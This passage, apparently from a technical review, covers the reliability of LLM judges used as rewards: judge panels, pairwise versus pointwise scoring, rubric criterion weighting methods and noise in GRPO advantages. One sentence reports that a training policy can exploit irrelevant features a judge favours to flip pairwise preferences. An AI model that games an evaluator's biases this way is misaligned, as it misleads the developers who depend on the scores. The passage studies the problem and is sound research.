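Adding criteria does not remove this judge's preferences for particular responses, so the coefficient has a ceiling with one judge, and getting close to it takes many criteria. One judge needs 75 criteria to reach 0.75, while two judges need 25 each. The number of criteria also sets a ceiling. With ten random criteria, even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.020/0.028 = 0.71.

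### How well one judge separates AI systems

Anand measured the one-judge ceiling on real benchmarks, with whole AI systems as the objects of measurement and test questions in place of criteria. The 42 systems were 14 models dating from 2024 to the present, each with three prompt configurations. They answered between 17 and 42 questions from each of MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three benchmarks of open-ended requests. A slightly different set of systems answered 30 questions that Anand selected. Nine judges scored every answer from 0 to 5 in three runs.

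Six of the judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a copy of one of the six obtained from a different provider. Anand added these three to find out how much the choice of judges matters.

| Questions | One-judge ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | One-judge ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
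| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Anand's selection | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

The numbers of judges are calculated for 30 questions and three runs. An Eρ² of 0.8 is a conventional threshold for acceptable reliability. On MT-Bench, including the three extra judges raises the number needed to reach that threshold from 5 to 25, so a coefficient means little unless the developer says which judges it generalizes to.

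More questions can substitute for a second judge only when the target reliability is well below the ceiling for one judge. On AlpacaEval 2, with all nine judges included, two judges with 30 questions are as reliable as one judge with 153. Near the ceiling, a small change in the estimated ceiling can greatly change the projected number of questions. For a version of MT-Bench with different scoring instructions, one analysis estimated that a single judge would need 860 questions to reach a reliability of 0.8. A second analysis, using slightly less data, found that no number of questions would be enough, because the estimated ceiling had fallen from 0.804 to 0.798.

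All these projections assume that averaging k judges divides the system-by-judge variance by k. Anand tested this by grouping the judges into panels of two or three, treating each panel's average as a single judge, and estimating that variance again. The new estimates were between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted values, with a median ratio of 1.01.

The copy of the same model from another provider added almost nothing, because it disagreed with the original only 1% to 5% as much as different current models disagreed with each other. Calling one model through three providers therefore still gives a developer only one judge.

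### Changing the scoring method instead of adding judges

Anand's main experiment used one generic set of instructions for all questions. MT-Bench has its own instructions, with a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. Anand compared the two methods on the 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges for which both had complete data. MT-Bench's method raised the systems' share of total variance from 4.8% to 8.4%, raised the one-judge ceiling from 0.62 to 0.80, and reduced the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 from 18 to 3.

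The instructions, the scale and the reference answers all changed together, so we can't tell which helped. Reference answers are a plausible candidate, since Gunjal and colleagues also got better training results when the judge was given one. Anand describes the change as free because it needs no extra calls, but it makes the judge's input longer, and one judge returned so many empty replies that Anand had to drop that judge.

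The choice of questions also matters. To build the fourth set, Anand had five systems answer 71 candidate questions, scored the answers with a judge not used in the main study, and kept the 38 questions on which the systems' scores differed most. Anand also tried a checklist for the selection but dropped it because it separated the systems about a quarter as well as a single rating from 0 to 5. The variance between systems on the 30 questions used was ten times that on MT-Bench (0.456 against 0.044). The interactions also grew, because systems tend to rank in different orders on questions that separate them sharply, so the ceiling with nine judges was still slightly below Arena-Hard's. The equivalent for a rubric is to keep criteria that separate rollouts, which the next section covers.

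### Scores or comparisons

So far the judge has scored one response at a time, which is called pointwise scoring. In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two responses and chooses the better one. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed reference model, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. The judges saw each pair in both orders, twice.

The judges agreed far more about the systems in this format. The system-by-judge variance was about a seventieth of the variance between systems, so the one-judge ceiling was 0.986. A single judge with 24 questions reached 0.93. Only 11 systems had complete data, and they ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, which made them easier to tell apart. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling fell to between 0.95 and 0.97.

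Comparisons may have a much smaller advantage than Anand suggests by contrasting these figures with pointwise ceilings of 0.60 to 0.80. Those ceilings come from the panel that includes the weak judge and the old judge. With the six current judges, two of the four pointwise ceilings are above 0.9.

Comparisons also introduce an error from the order of the answers, which pointwise scores don't have. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. If every system goes first against the same reference, a constant advantage cancels when systems are compared, as a judge's severity does within a group. But the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, and reached 25 points for one of them. Judging each pair in both orders corrects for this but doubles the number of calls.

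Comparisons look less reliable when responses are similar in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and also scored every answer separately from 1 to 10. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The comparisons still produced a winner, but a developer would need 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. The judges saw the answers in random order, so the position effect may explain some of the inconsistency. Rollouts from one policy are probably closer to these pairs than to Anand's systems.

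A policy in training could also learn to exploit pairwise comparisons more easily than separate scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features the judge likes in a response reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

The number of calls is another obstacle to pairwise judging. For 16 rollouts, a pointwise judge that gives each one a single overall rating needs 16 calls. Comparing each rollout with one fixed reference answer in both orders takes 32, and comparing every pair of rollouts in both orders takes 240.

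### The smallest difference a design can detect

The variance between the objects of measurement is often the least certain part of a reliability estimate. With 42 systems, the confidence interval for the variance between them was wider than the estimate itself. Anand therefore prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which doesn't contain this variance:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

The factor 2 appears because both scores contain error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The interval for this quantity extended only about 7% on either side of the estimate. A true difference equal to the MDD would be statistically significant only half the time, so a study that needs to detect such a difference should aim for a smaller MDD.

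With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the MDD was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Anand also collected 60 improvements that papers had claimed on judge-scored benchmarks, with a median of 0.28 points after conversion to the same scale. All 17 of the improvements on MT-Bench were below 0.54, the MDD for that benchmark's full set of 80 questions.

These thresholds are high because they include the disagreement between all nine judges and use the generic instructions. They suit a claim that one system is better by the standards of judges in general. Someone who claims only that one named judge scores a system higher can treat that judge as fixed, which removes the system-by-judge variance from the error and lowers the threshold.

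In the invented example, one judge with a fixed rubric of ten criteria has an MDD of 0.27 on a reward from 0 to 1. About three quarters of all pairs of rollouts would differ by less than that. The reward could still be used for training, because GRPO uses differences of any size without testing them for significance. The MDD is more useful after training, for checking whether one policy scores higher than another on a judged benchmark.

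### When repeated runs are worth their cost

For a fixed number of calls, a second judge is usually better than a second run. Either one halves the variance from run noise, since run noise is independent between judges, but a second judge also halves the variance from stable disagreement between judges. When Anand looked for the most precise design at several budgets, one run was always best. On MT-Bench, the best design was 30 questions with four judges for 120 calls per system, and 108 questions with ten judges for 1,080 calls.

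The argument depends on another judge of similar quality being available at the same price. A developer with only one judge can still use repeats, but the gain is small. In the invented example with a fixed rubric, unlimited runs of one judge would raise Eρ² from 0.75 to 0.78.

The pilot study still needs repeats, each with a new reply from the judge. Anand's first results showed no run noise because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies and returned copies for 99.8% of the repeated requests. Anand noticed this because the software had recorded an identifier for each reply.

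In the invented example, stored replies would raise the estimate of σ²(rjc) from 0.030 to 0.045, and the projection would show no benefit from repeats.

The number of repeats can also differ between responses. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats each response's average score and variance as unknown, and gives more of the calls to responses whose scores vary most, to minimize the largest error in any estimated average. For a rubric, this would mean repeating mainly the borderline verdicts, which have the most run noise.

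### From systems to single responses

Anand's ceilings don't apply directly to rewards, because some variance components count differently. When systems are compared over all possible questions, one system being unusually good at a particular question is error. In a GRPO group, all the responses answer the same prompt, so the same difference is signal. But disagreement between judges over a particular answer no longer averages out over many questions, as it does when comparing systems.

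We can use Anand's published variance components to estimate how reliably one judge ranks different systems' answers to the same question, counting system variance and system-by-question variance as signal. On MT-Bench with all nine judges admitted, this reliability is at most 0.53, even with unlimited runs, compared with a ceiling of 0.60 for ranking the systems themselves. Anand's selection of questions that separate systems raises the ceiling for ranking systems to 0.75 but leaves the ceiling for ranking individual answers at 0.53.

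Rollouts from one policy are also likely to be more alike than these systems, which would lower the reliability further. Even among systems, the variance between them fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the total on three of the four sets of questions when only the ten current frontier models were included.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides variance components for single responses. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each on the five official criteria of a national exam, with totals from 0 to 1,000. The variance between essays on the same topic was 13,716. The variance from the judge-by-essay interaction was 3,471, and the variance from run noise was 1,877. The first column of the table below shows the reliability we calculate for ranking essays on one topic. The second shows what it would be if the essays were half as far apart in quality and the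 errors stayed the same.

| Design | Eρ², essays as measured | Eρ², essays half as far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 run | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 1 judge, 2 runs | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1 judge, unlimited runs | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 judges, 1 run | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 4 judges, 1 run | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The criteria are fixed here, so the judges are the main source of error, and adding a second judge improves reliability more than any number of repeats. The second column probably applies better to a developer with similar rollouts, who would need four judges to match the reliability of one judge on the essays.

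In both studies, validity improved less than reliability. Sunkavalli's judges each had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, and averaging repeated calls made the scores more stable but not more accurate. Anand found that larger panels helped somewhat on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised Eρ² from 0.71 to 0.96 and the rank correlation with the experts from 0.60 to 0.71, but the correlation stopped improving several designs before the largest one.

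### How far to trust a small pilot

Jiang, Raymond and colleagues (2022), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Confidence Interval Methods for Generalizability Coefficient*, simulated tests in which two raters scored 100 people on 20 yes-or-no items. The true dependability coefficient was 0.57. Estimates of it had a standard deviation of about 0.08, so a single study could easily have produced an estimate of 0.45 or 0.70.

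They recommend always reporting a confidence interval, calculated with a parametric bootstrap. This method generates many artificial data sets from the estimated components, analyzes each one, and records how much the coefficient varies. For yes-or-no scores, its 95% intervals contained the true coefficient 95% of the time. Intervals from resampling the original data, a more familiar kind of bootstrap, did so only 61% of the time. The parametric bootstrap was less accurate for the variance between raters. With three to five raters, its intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, and adding more people lowered that percentage further.

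Errors of this kind can change the decision. Suppose the true response-by-judge variance in the invented example is 0.010 instead of 0.005. With random criteria, doubling the judges would give an Eρ² of 0.57 and doubling the criteria would give 0.55, so adding judges would now be the better choice. The ceiling on Eρ² with one judge would be 0.67 instead of 0.80. A developer can check for this by repeating the projection with the variance components set to both ends of their confidence intervals.

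Some pilots are too small to support any decision. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) used the same approach to find out how many times a question must be put to an AI model to get a reliable count of the brands it names. The projection showed that a single run was enough with 250 questions, but the data from five questions to one model were insufficient to choose a number of runs.

A decision study can more easily find the best change to a design than predict the design's exact reliability. In Messing's simulations under standard assumptions, the projections identified the most useful change every time. Messing also tested the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, using a pilot to decide how to divide a fixed number of calls among questions, wordings and repeats. At larger budgets, the resulting estimates had about half the error of those from a single wording. MMLU has an answer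 key and needs no judge, so the result supports this way of allocating calls but doesn't test it on judge scores.

Estimates of the variance components can also go out of date. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. A uniform shift would cancel within a group, but this update also reduced agreement with human scores. Developers should therefore estimate the components again when they change the judge's version.

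### When calls have different prices

The number of calls is a convenient but rough measure of cost, because prices per call differ widely. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three inexpensive language models judged the same 5,003 combinations of response and criterion. The most expensive cost 11 times as much as the cheapest, so a developer could run a panel of cheap judges for the price of one expensive judge.

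Decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, are even cheaper. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. Adding a decision model to the panel would cost almost nothing, but it would be a less independent judge than its different design suggests. When the decision models were confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict more than 85% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

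Adding a cheap judge can also make the average worse. If two judges have independent errors and equal weights, adding the second helps only if its error variance is less than three times the first's. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) instead weights each judge by the inverse of its error variance. It also describes how to divide a budget between judges with different prices and noise levels when the noise levels are unknown at the start. On artificial data and on HelpSteer2, a set of rated AI responses, this way of dividing the budget gave better estimates than dividing the calls equally.

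Suppose a developer with the fixed rubric adds a second judge whose error variance is twice that of the first, 0.019 instead of 0.0095. Eρ² rises from 0.75 to 0.80 if the judges are weighted equally, and to 0.82 if the first judge gets two thirds of the weight.

Using a separate call for each criterion, as the invented example assumes, multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. Separate calls also bring a judge's errors on different criteria closer to the assumed independence. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each of the five essay criteria in a separate call, the typical correlation between a judge's errors on different criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

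## Selecting, splitting and weighting rubric criteria

A decision study can show that adding ten criteria would help, but not which ten to write or which existing ones to change, because its variance components are averages. In the invented example, the response-by-criterion variance of 0.080 could come from ten criteria that all separate the rollouts moderately well, or from four that separate them sharply and six that every rollout passes.

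### Criteria that separate no rollouts

A criterion that every rollout in a group passes, or that every rollout fails, adds the same amount to each reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled groups of rollouts from two models on 1,300 task prompts and had GPT-5.4 mini check every criterion. Depending on the model and dataset, 17% to 26% of the criteria were passed by every rollout in the group, and another 20% to 33% were failed by every rollout. The human-assigned weights did not predict which criteria these would be. About half of the highest-weighted criteria gave every rollout in the group the same result.

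Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found an even larger share in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Across twelve combinations of dataset and policy, the whole group received identical verdicts on 52% to 81% of criteria.

When all rollouts in a group get nearly the same reward, either the responses are alike or the rubric doesn't capture the differences between them. The training method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) leaves both kinds of group out of policy training, but saves those with varied responses to train the model that writes the rubrics.

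### Splitting broad criteria

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method for writing sharper rubrics, in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. A language model drafts criteria from the task prompt and eight sample responses. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. In the fever example, if most responses met "says when to seek medical help", the model could split it into "names difficulty breathing as a reason for urgent care" and "gives a temperature at which to call a doctor".

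One filter then drops any criterion that favors the answers of a weak model (Llama 3 8B) over those of a stronger one (GPT-4o), and another drops criteria that largely overlap with existing ones. The cycle ends when the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The first filter relies on the stronger model giving the better answer. Shen and colleagues recommend turning it off where people may prefer caution or brevity. Too much splitting can also produce criteria that depend on quirks of the eight samples. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) lists too much and too little splitting among the common faults of model-written checklists, along with criteria unrelated to the request, such as whether three bullet points about Paris are "engaging".

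The case for splitting criteria and removing overlaps rests on an upper bound on how often a rubric prefers the worse of two responses. Each criterion casts a vote of +1 or −1 on which response is better. Its edge μ is the average vote when the correct vote is +1, so a criterion that is right 70% of the time has an edge of 0.4. In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weights, the same edge, the same noise variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between their noise. The bound is then:

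P(wrong) ≤ exp(−mμ² / (2σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

An edge of 0.4 implies a noise variance of 0.84. If the noise is independent across criteria, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 0.51 to 0.15. If the noise has a correlation of 0.2 between criteria, the bound falls only from 0.74 to 0.67, and no number of criteria would bring it below 0.62. The factor in square brackets also limits a panel of judges with shared errors. The bound is too loose to predict accuracy, since it gives 0.91 for a single criterion that is wrong 30% of the time.

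Shen and colleagues also use the correlations to set the weights. Their "whitened" weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criterion scores and 1 is a vector of ones. An advantage of these weights is that they can be computed without knowing the criteria's edges. Suppose two of three criteria correlate at 0.9 and the third is uncorrelated with both. Equal weighting puts 67% of the total weight on the correlated pair, and whitening reduces this to 59%. If all three criteria had the same edge, the bound would be lowest with 51% on the pair, so whitening removes only part of the double counting.

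The table shows how often two judges preferred the correct response, in percent. JudgeBench has 350 pairs here, and PPE has about 10,200 human preferences from ordinary chatbot use.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| Written from the task prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 |
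| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Split and filtered, weights set by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| Split and filtered, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 |

Rubrics written from the task prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to below chance. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also have contributed, because a rubric gives no basis for choosing between responses that satisfy it equally.

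Sample responses account for 24 of the 30 points between GPT-4o's worst and best JudgeBench results. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) likewise found that models wrote more task-specific criteria when given examples. The full method reached 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, but only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, so Gemini's responses may have worked partly as reference answers.

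Shen and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B. The training reward rose by up to 160% with the new method and by 10% to 20% with earlier rubrics, but these figures aren't comparable because each run used its own rubric to compute the reward. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test of general abilities, the model gained 4.9 points with whitened weights, 3.4 with equal weights, and 1.3 with the unsplit rubrics written from sample responses. More of the improvement therefore came from the criteria than from the weights.

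### Weighting by variance across rollouts

A developer can also keep the rubric and give more weight to the criteria that currently separate the rollouts. POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues, does this by multiplying each criterion's human weight by a factor that it updates after each pass through the training data. It calculates the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts across the group of rollouts, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass rate of p, and divides this by the weighted average for criteria in the same category, such as accuracy or completeness. The target factor is halfway between this ratio and 1, within limits of 0.67 and 1.5, and the current factor moves a fifth of the way towards it on each pass. Each category keeps the same share of the reward.

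Suppose all four rollouts in the fever example had avoided aspirin, and the rubric had only one category. If the same verdicts kept recurring, POW3R would lower the aspirin criterion's share of the weight from 31% to 20%, and the standard deviation of the rewards would grow by 19%. But no advantage would change by more than 0.02. Taking weight from a criterion on which every rollout gets the same verdict only stretches the rewards, and GRPO removes the stretch when it divides by the standard deviation. The 25% to 37% growth in reward spread that Tyagi and colleagues report therefore overstates the change in the training signal. POW3R does affect that signal when it changes the relative weights of criteria that separate the rollouts. It also makes those criteria count for more when the rollouts all get the same verdict on the other criteria in their category.

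The POW3R experiments compared reward methods on three policies for tasks with images and three for HealthBench, with three runs per setting. POW3R scored 1.6 to 3.1 points higher than fixed weights. On average, nearly half of this gain came from giving all categories equal weight, which requires no information about the rollouts. The changing weights added the remaining 0.8 to 2.2 points. In one comparison, POW3R reached a validation score of 46% by step 83, while fixed weights took until step 249. The checkpoints were 83 steps apart, so this speed-up is approximate.

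*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) introduces DIVA, which weights each criterion by the variance of its scores across the candidate responses. DIVA improved Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 11.8%. Yazdani and colleagues compared DIVA and POW3R with fixed weights, using one training run per method. POW3R finished 0.9 points above fixed weights and DIVA 0.7 points below. DIVA and POW3R both use the same weights for every rollout in a group, which avoids the drift that occurred when a judge chose the weights for each travel plan.

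*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, weights criteria by failure rate instead of variance. Each criterion's weight is proportional to λ + (1 − p), where λ is a constant and 1 − p is the failure rate, so criteria that the policy fails more often get more weight. Near step 110, the evaluation score was about 0.75 with this weighting and 0.70 without it.

Variance across rollouts can also be noise. If a criterion is so vague that the judge's verdict is a coin toss for every rollout, its variance will be near the maximum. Weighting by variance would then favor the least reliable criterion. A developer can correct for this by running the judge twice and counting a difference between rollouts only if it appears both times. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent bias in the judge would also affect their weights.

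### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, uses item response theory, which Choi and colleagues applied to different wordings of the judge's instructions. Here each criterion takes the place of a test question. The probability that a rollout of quality z meets criterion j is:

P = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

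where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a pass is as likely as a fail, and the discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the probability rises around that point. The reward is the value of z that best explains the rollout's verdicts, assuming that quality is normally distributed around 0.

Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth one point each, both with a discrimination of 1. The moderate criterion has a difficulty of 0, so a rollout of average quality meets it half the time. The hard one has a difficulty of 2, so an average rollout meets it only 2% of the time. If quality has a variance of 1, the reward for a rollout that passes only the hard criterion is the z that maximizes:

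ln F(z − 2) + ln(1 − F(z)) − z²/2

The first term represents the pass on the hard criterion, the second represents the fail on the moderate one, and the third represents the assumed distribution of quality. The maximum is at z = 0.62. For a rollout that passes only the moderate criterion, the expression is ln F(z) + ln(1 − F(z − 2)) − z²/2, and its maximum is at z = 0.43. The table shows the results for a group of four rollouts with different verdicts.

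| Criteria passed | Reward from points | Advantage | Inferred quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.41 | −0.52 | −1.47 |
| Moderate only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | −0.08 |
| Hard only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Both | 1 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The two middle rollouts tie on points, but the one that passes the hard criterion has a higher inferred quality, because poor rollouts almost never pass it.

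This depends on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape as the normal curve, a rollout's rank depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria it passes, so the two rollouts would still tie. The normal curve fits the verdicts slightly better. It gave a passed criterion a higher probability than a failed one 87.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the logistic curve.

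An unexpected pass may also be the judge's mistake. Under these assumptions, about 8% of all rollouts would meet the hard criterion. If the judge wrongly credited 10% of the others, as Claude Haiku did with missing elements in Louis Zhu's test, more than half of the passes would be false. Yazdani and colleagues tried a model with a minimum pass probability, which can represent such errors, but it didn't predict the verdicts any better.

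Eight rollouts are too few to estimate two parameters for every criterion, so a small network predicts the parameters from the text of the task prompt and the criterion. The network learns from new verdicts during training. Its predicted difficulties correlated with the actual failure rates at 0.38 to 0.48.

After training on four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria with this reward than with fixed points. The difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Each condition had a single training run, so the 1.7 points could partly be luck. But the gains for Qwen3.5-4B were largest on criteria that the untrained policy often failed, as they should be if the method works.

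In another test, Yazdani and colleagues predicted each verdict from the rollout's other verdicts. For a given criterion, the quality inferred from the other verdicts was higher for a passing rollout than for a failing one 65.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. The plain average of those verdicts did just as well, so this test provides no evidence that the inferred quality ranks rollouts better than the average does.

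### Judging only the informative criteria

The same parameters help decide which criteria to judge at all. Fisher information measures how much a verdict is expected to narrow down the quality z:

Iⱼ(z) = aⱼ² f(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))² / (P(1 − P))

where f is the normal density. The information is highest when a rollout's quality equals the criterion's difficulty. For a rollout of average quality, the moderate criterion in the example has an information of 0.64 and the hard one 0.13. For a rollout with a quality of 2, these values are reversed. The software adds up each criterion's information over the group, sends the criterion with the highest total to the judge, updates the estimated qualities and repeats.

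When Qwen3.5-4B was trained using Rubric Response Theory with half of the criteria judged, it scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric, but 1.3 points below Rubric Response Theory with the full rubric on the points-weighted score. Judging half of the criteria shortened each training step by 24% to 29% on two datasets where Yazdani and colleagues measured time. Ordinary GRPO lost 2.3 points when it used a random half of the criteria.

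### One quality or several

Generalizability theory describes a rubric by its average error. Item response theory adds separate parameters for each criterion and a precision that depends on the rollout's quality. It can show, for example, that a rubric of easy criteria distinguishes well among weak rollouts but poorly among strong ones. But it assumes that all criteria measure one shared quality and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is known.

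The first assumption often fails for rubrics, whose criteria may be unrelated. An item response model gives a low discrimination to a criterion unrelated to the others. If avoiding aspirin is such a criterion, a rollout could recommend aspirin and lose almost no reward.

Item response theory also tends to increase the influence of correlated criteria because they seem to measure the shared quality, while whitening reduces their weight because they may be redundant. Criteria can agree for either reason, so the verdicts alone do not show which treatment is right.

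Yazdani and colleagues tested the independence assumption. The inferred quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, and the rest was concentrated in pairs whose criteria had similar wording. The model treats these near-duplicates as separate evidence, so removing overlapping criteria first, as Shen and colleagues do, would reduce the problem.

Rubric Response Theory also has no term for the judge, although other item response models include rater severity. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately changed some verdicts to compare how much errors distorted the advantages under Rubric Response Theory and under a simple count. The distortion was smaller under Rubric Response Theory when the errors were concentrated on particular criteria, but slightly larger when they favored long responses or affected all criteria equally.

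### Information against importance

A criterion's weight can reflect how much it should matter in a good answer or how much the policy can currently learn from it. For example, when a parent asks about a child's fever, a criterion for suggesting that they write down temperatures may matter little even though half the rollouts in a group meet it and half don't. Avoiding aspirin may matter a great deal, but every rollout may score the same on it.

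This conflict is most serious for rare but harmful failures. Suppose one rollout in 16 recommends aspirin. That criterion's variance is 0.059, less than a quarter of an evenly split criterion's. Weights proportional to variance would therefore reduce the penalty for recommending aspirin just when the policy has almost stopped doing so. POW3R limits the reduction because its factor cannot fall below 0.67. *CompoWorld*'s weighting also makes rare failures count for less. In Rubric Response Theory, by contrast, if a rollout had a 90% chance of passing a criterion, failing it affects the estimate nine times as strongly as passing it. This helps only if the criterion's discrimination isn't close to zero.

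Reweighting can't help with an important criterion that no rollout meets, because every rollout gets the same score on it and that score cancels at any weight. *RuACT* (2026) instead uses a teacher model to guide the policy on such criteria and splits them into smaller ones.

Tyagi et al. and Yazdani et al. both evaluated their policies with the original weights, so a change in the scoring standard cannot explain their gains. Developers can do the same. They can also exempt safety criteria from reweighting during training, because safety failures should still carry the full penalty after they become rare.

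## Theory of noisy rewards in policy optimization

Eρ² describes how well a reward ranks the rollouts in a group, but the policy learns from advantages. A reward error's effect on learning depends on its size and on whether it recurs. Errors that change at random from one scoring to the next mostly slow learning, while an error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature can change what the policy learns.

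### From reliability to advantages

Suppose the reward of each rollout is its universe score plus an error, rᵢ = tᵢ + eᵢ. The errors have a mean of zero and are independent of the universe scores and of each other. In a large group, they average out of the group mean, and the standard deviation of the rewards approaches √(σ²(r) + σ²(δ)). The true advantage A* and the observed advantage A are then:

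A*ᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄) / σ(r)

Aᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄ + eᵢ) / √(σ²(r) + σ²(δ))

Both have a variance of 1, so their correlation equals their covariance. The errors contribute nothing to it, which leaves:

corr(A, A*) = σ²(r) / (σ(r) √(σ²(r) + σ²(δ))) = √Eρ²

In the invented example with one judge and ten random criteria, Eρ² was 0.53, so the correlation is 0.73. A rollout with a true advantage of 1 receives an observed advantage of 0.73 on average. Random error therefore shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. Small groups add a further bias, because GRPO estimates the mean and standard deviation from the same rollouts it scores. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group.

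If the training method subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, random error makes individual updates more variable but doesn't change the expected update. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves the corresponding result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds. The variance of the rewards within a group grows by a factor of 1/Eρ², so a developer needs roughly 1/Eρ² times as many rollouts for an equally precise update, or almost twice as many at a reliability of 0.53. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a rollout's reward is unrelated to how strongly the rollout can move the policy's parameters.

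A developer can spend a budget on more rollouts or on more judges per rollout. If a new rollout costs c times as much as one judge's pass over the rubric, and each judge's error is independent, we calculate that the best number of judges is about:

√(c × error variance of one judge / true variance)

With the fixed rubric from the decision study, the error variance is 0.0095 and the true variance is 0.028. If rollouts cost ten times as much as scoring, the formula gives 1.8 judges, so two would be sensible. If the costs are equal, it gives 0.6, so the developer should use one judge and sample more rollouts. The calculation covers only random error, so a second judge may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

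### How often an advantage has the right sign

Zheng and colleagues derive how often an advantage has the right sign for a response whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the group mean. Subtracting the group mean also subtracts a small part of the response's own error, so the remaining error has a variance of σ²(δ)(1 − 1/G). If the errors are normally distributed, the probability of the right sign is:

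P(right sign) = F(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

F is the cumulative normal distribution, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the true variance divided by the error variance. In terms of the reliability Eρ², SNR = Eρ²/(1 − Eρ²). We calculated the last column of the table ourselves, for a response drawn at random from a group with normally distributed quality.

| Eρ² | SNR | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean, 8 rollouts | Right sign, random response |
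|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The last column is lower because most responses are less than one standard deviation from the mean. The signs of their estimated advantages flip more easily, but these errors matter less because the true advantages are small.

The formula has no threshold at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, although *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, describes learning as unreliable below that ratio. Even at a reliability of 0.2, more signs are right than wrong, and over many groups the correct part of the updates accumulates while the random part largely cancels.

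Zheng and colleagues call their formula a best case, partly because real judges have systematic biases. They also argue that errors shared by responses to the same task prompt make matters worse. This is true only of errors that affect some but not all of the responses, because an error common to the whole group cancels out.

### When rollouts become alike

As training narrows the differences between rollouts, the rewards become less reliable because of the range restriction described earlier. The table keeps the error variance at 0.0175, as in the invented example, and assumes groups of eight for the signs.

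| True variance | Eρ² | Correlation with true advantage | Right sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Standard deviation of the noise in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
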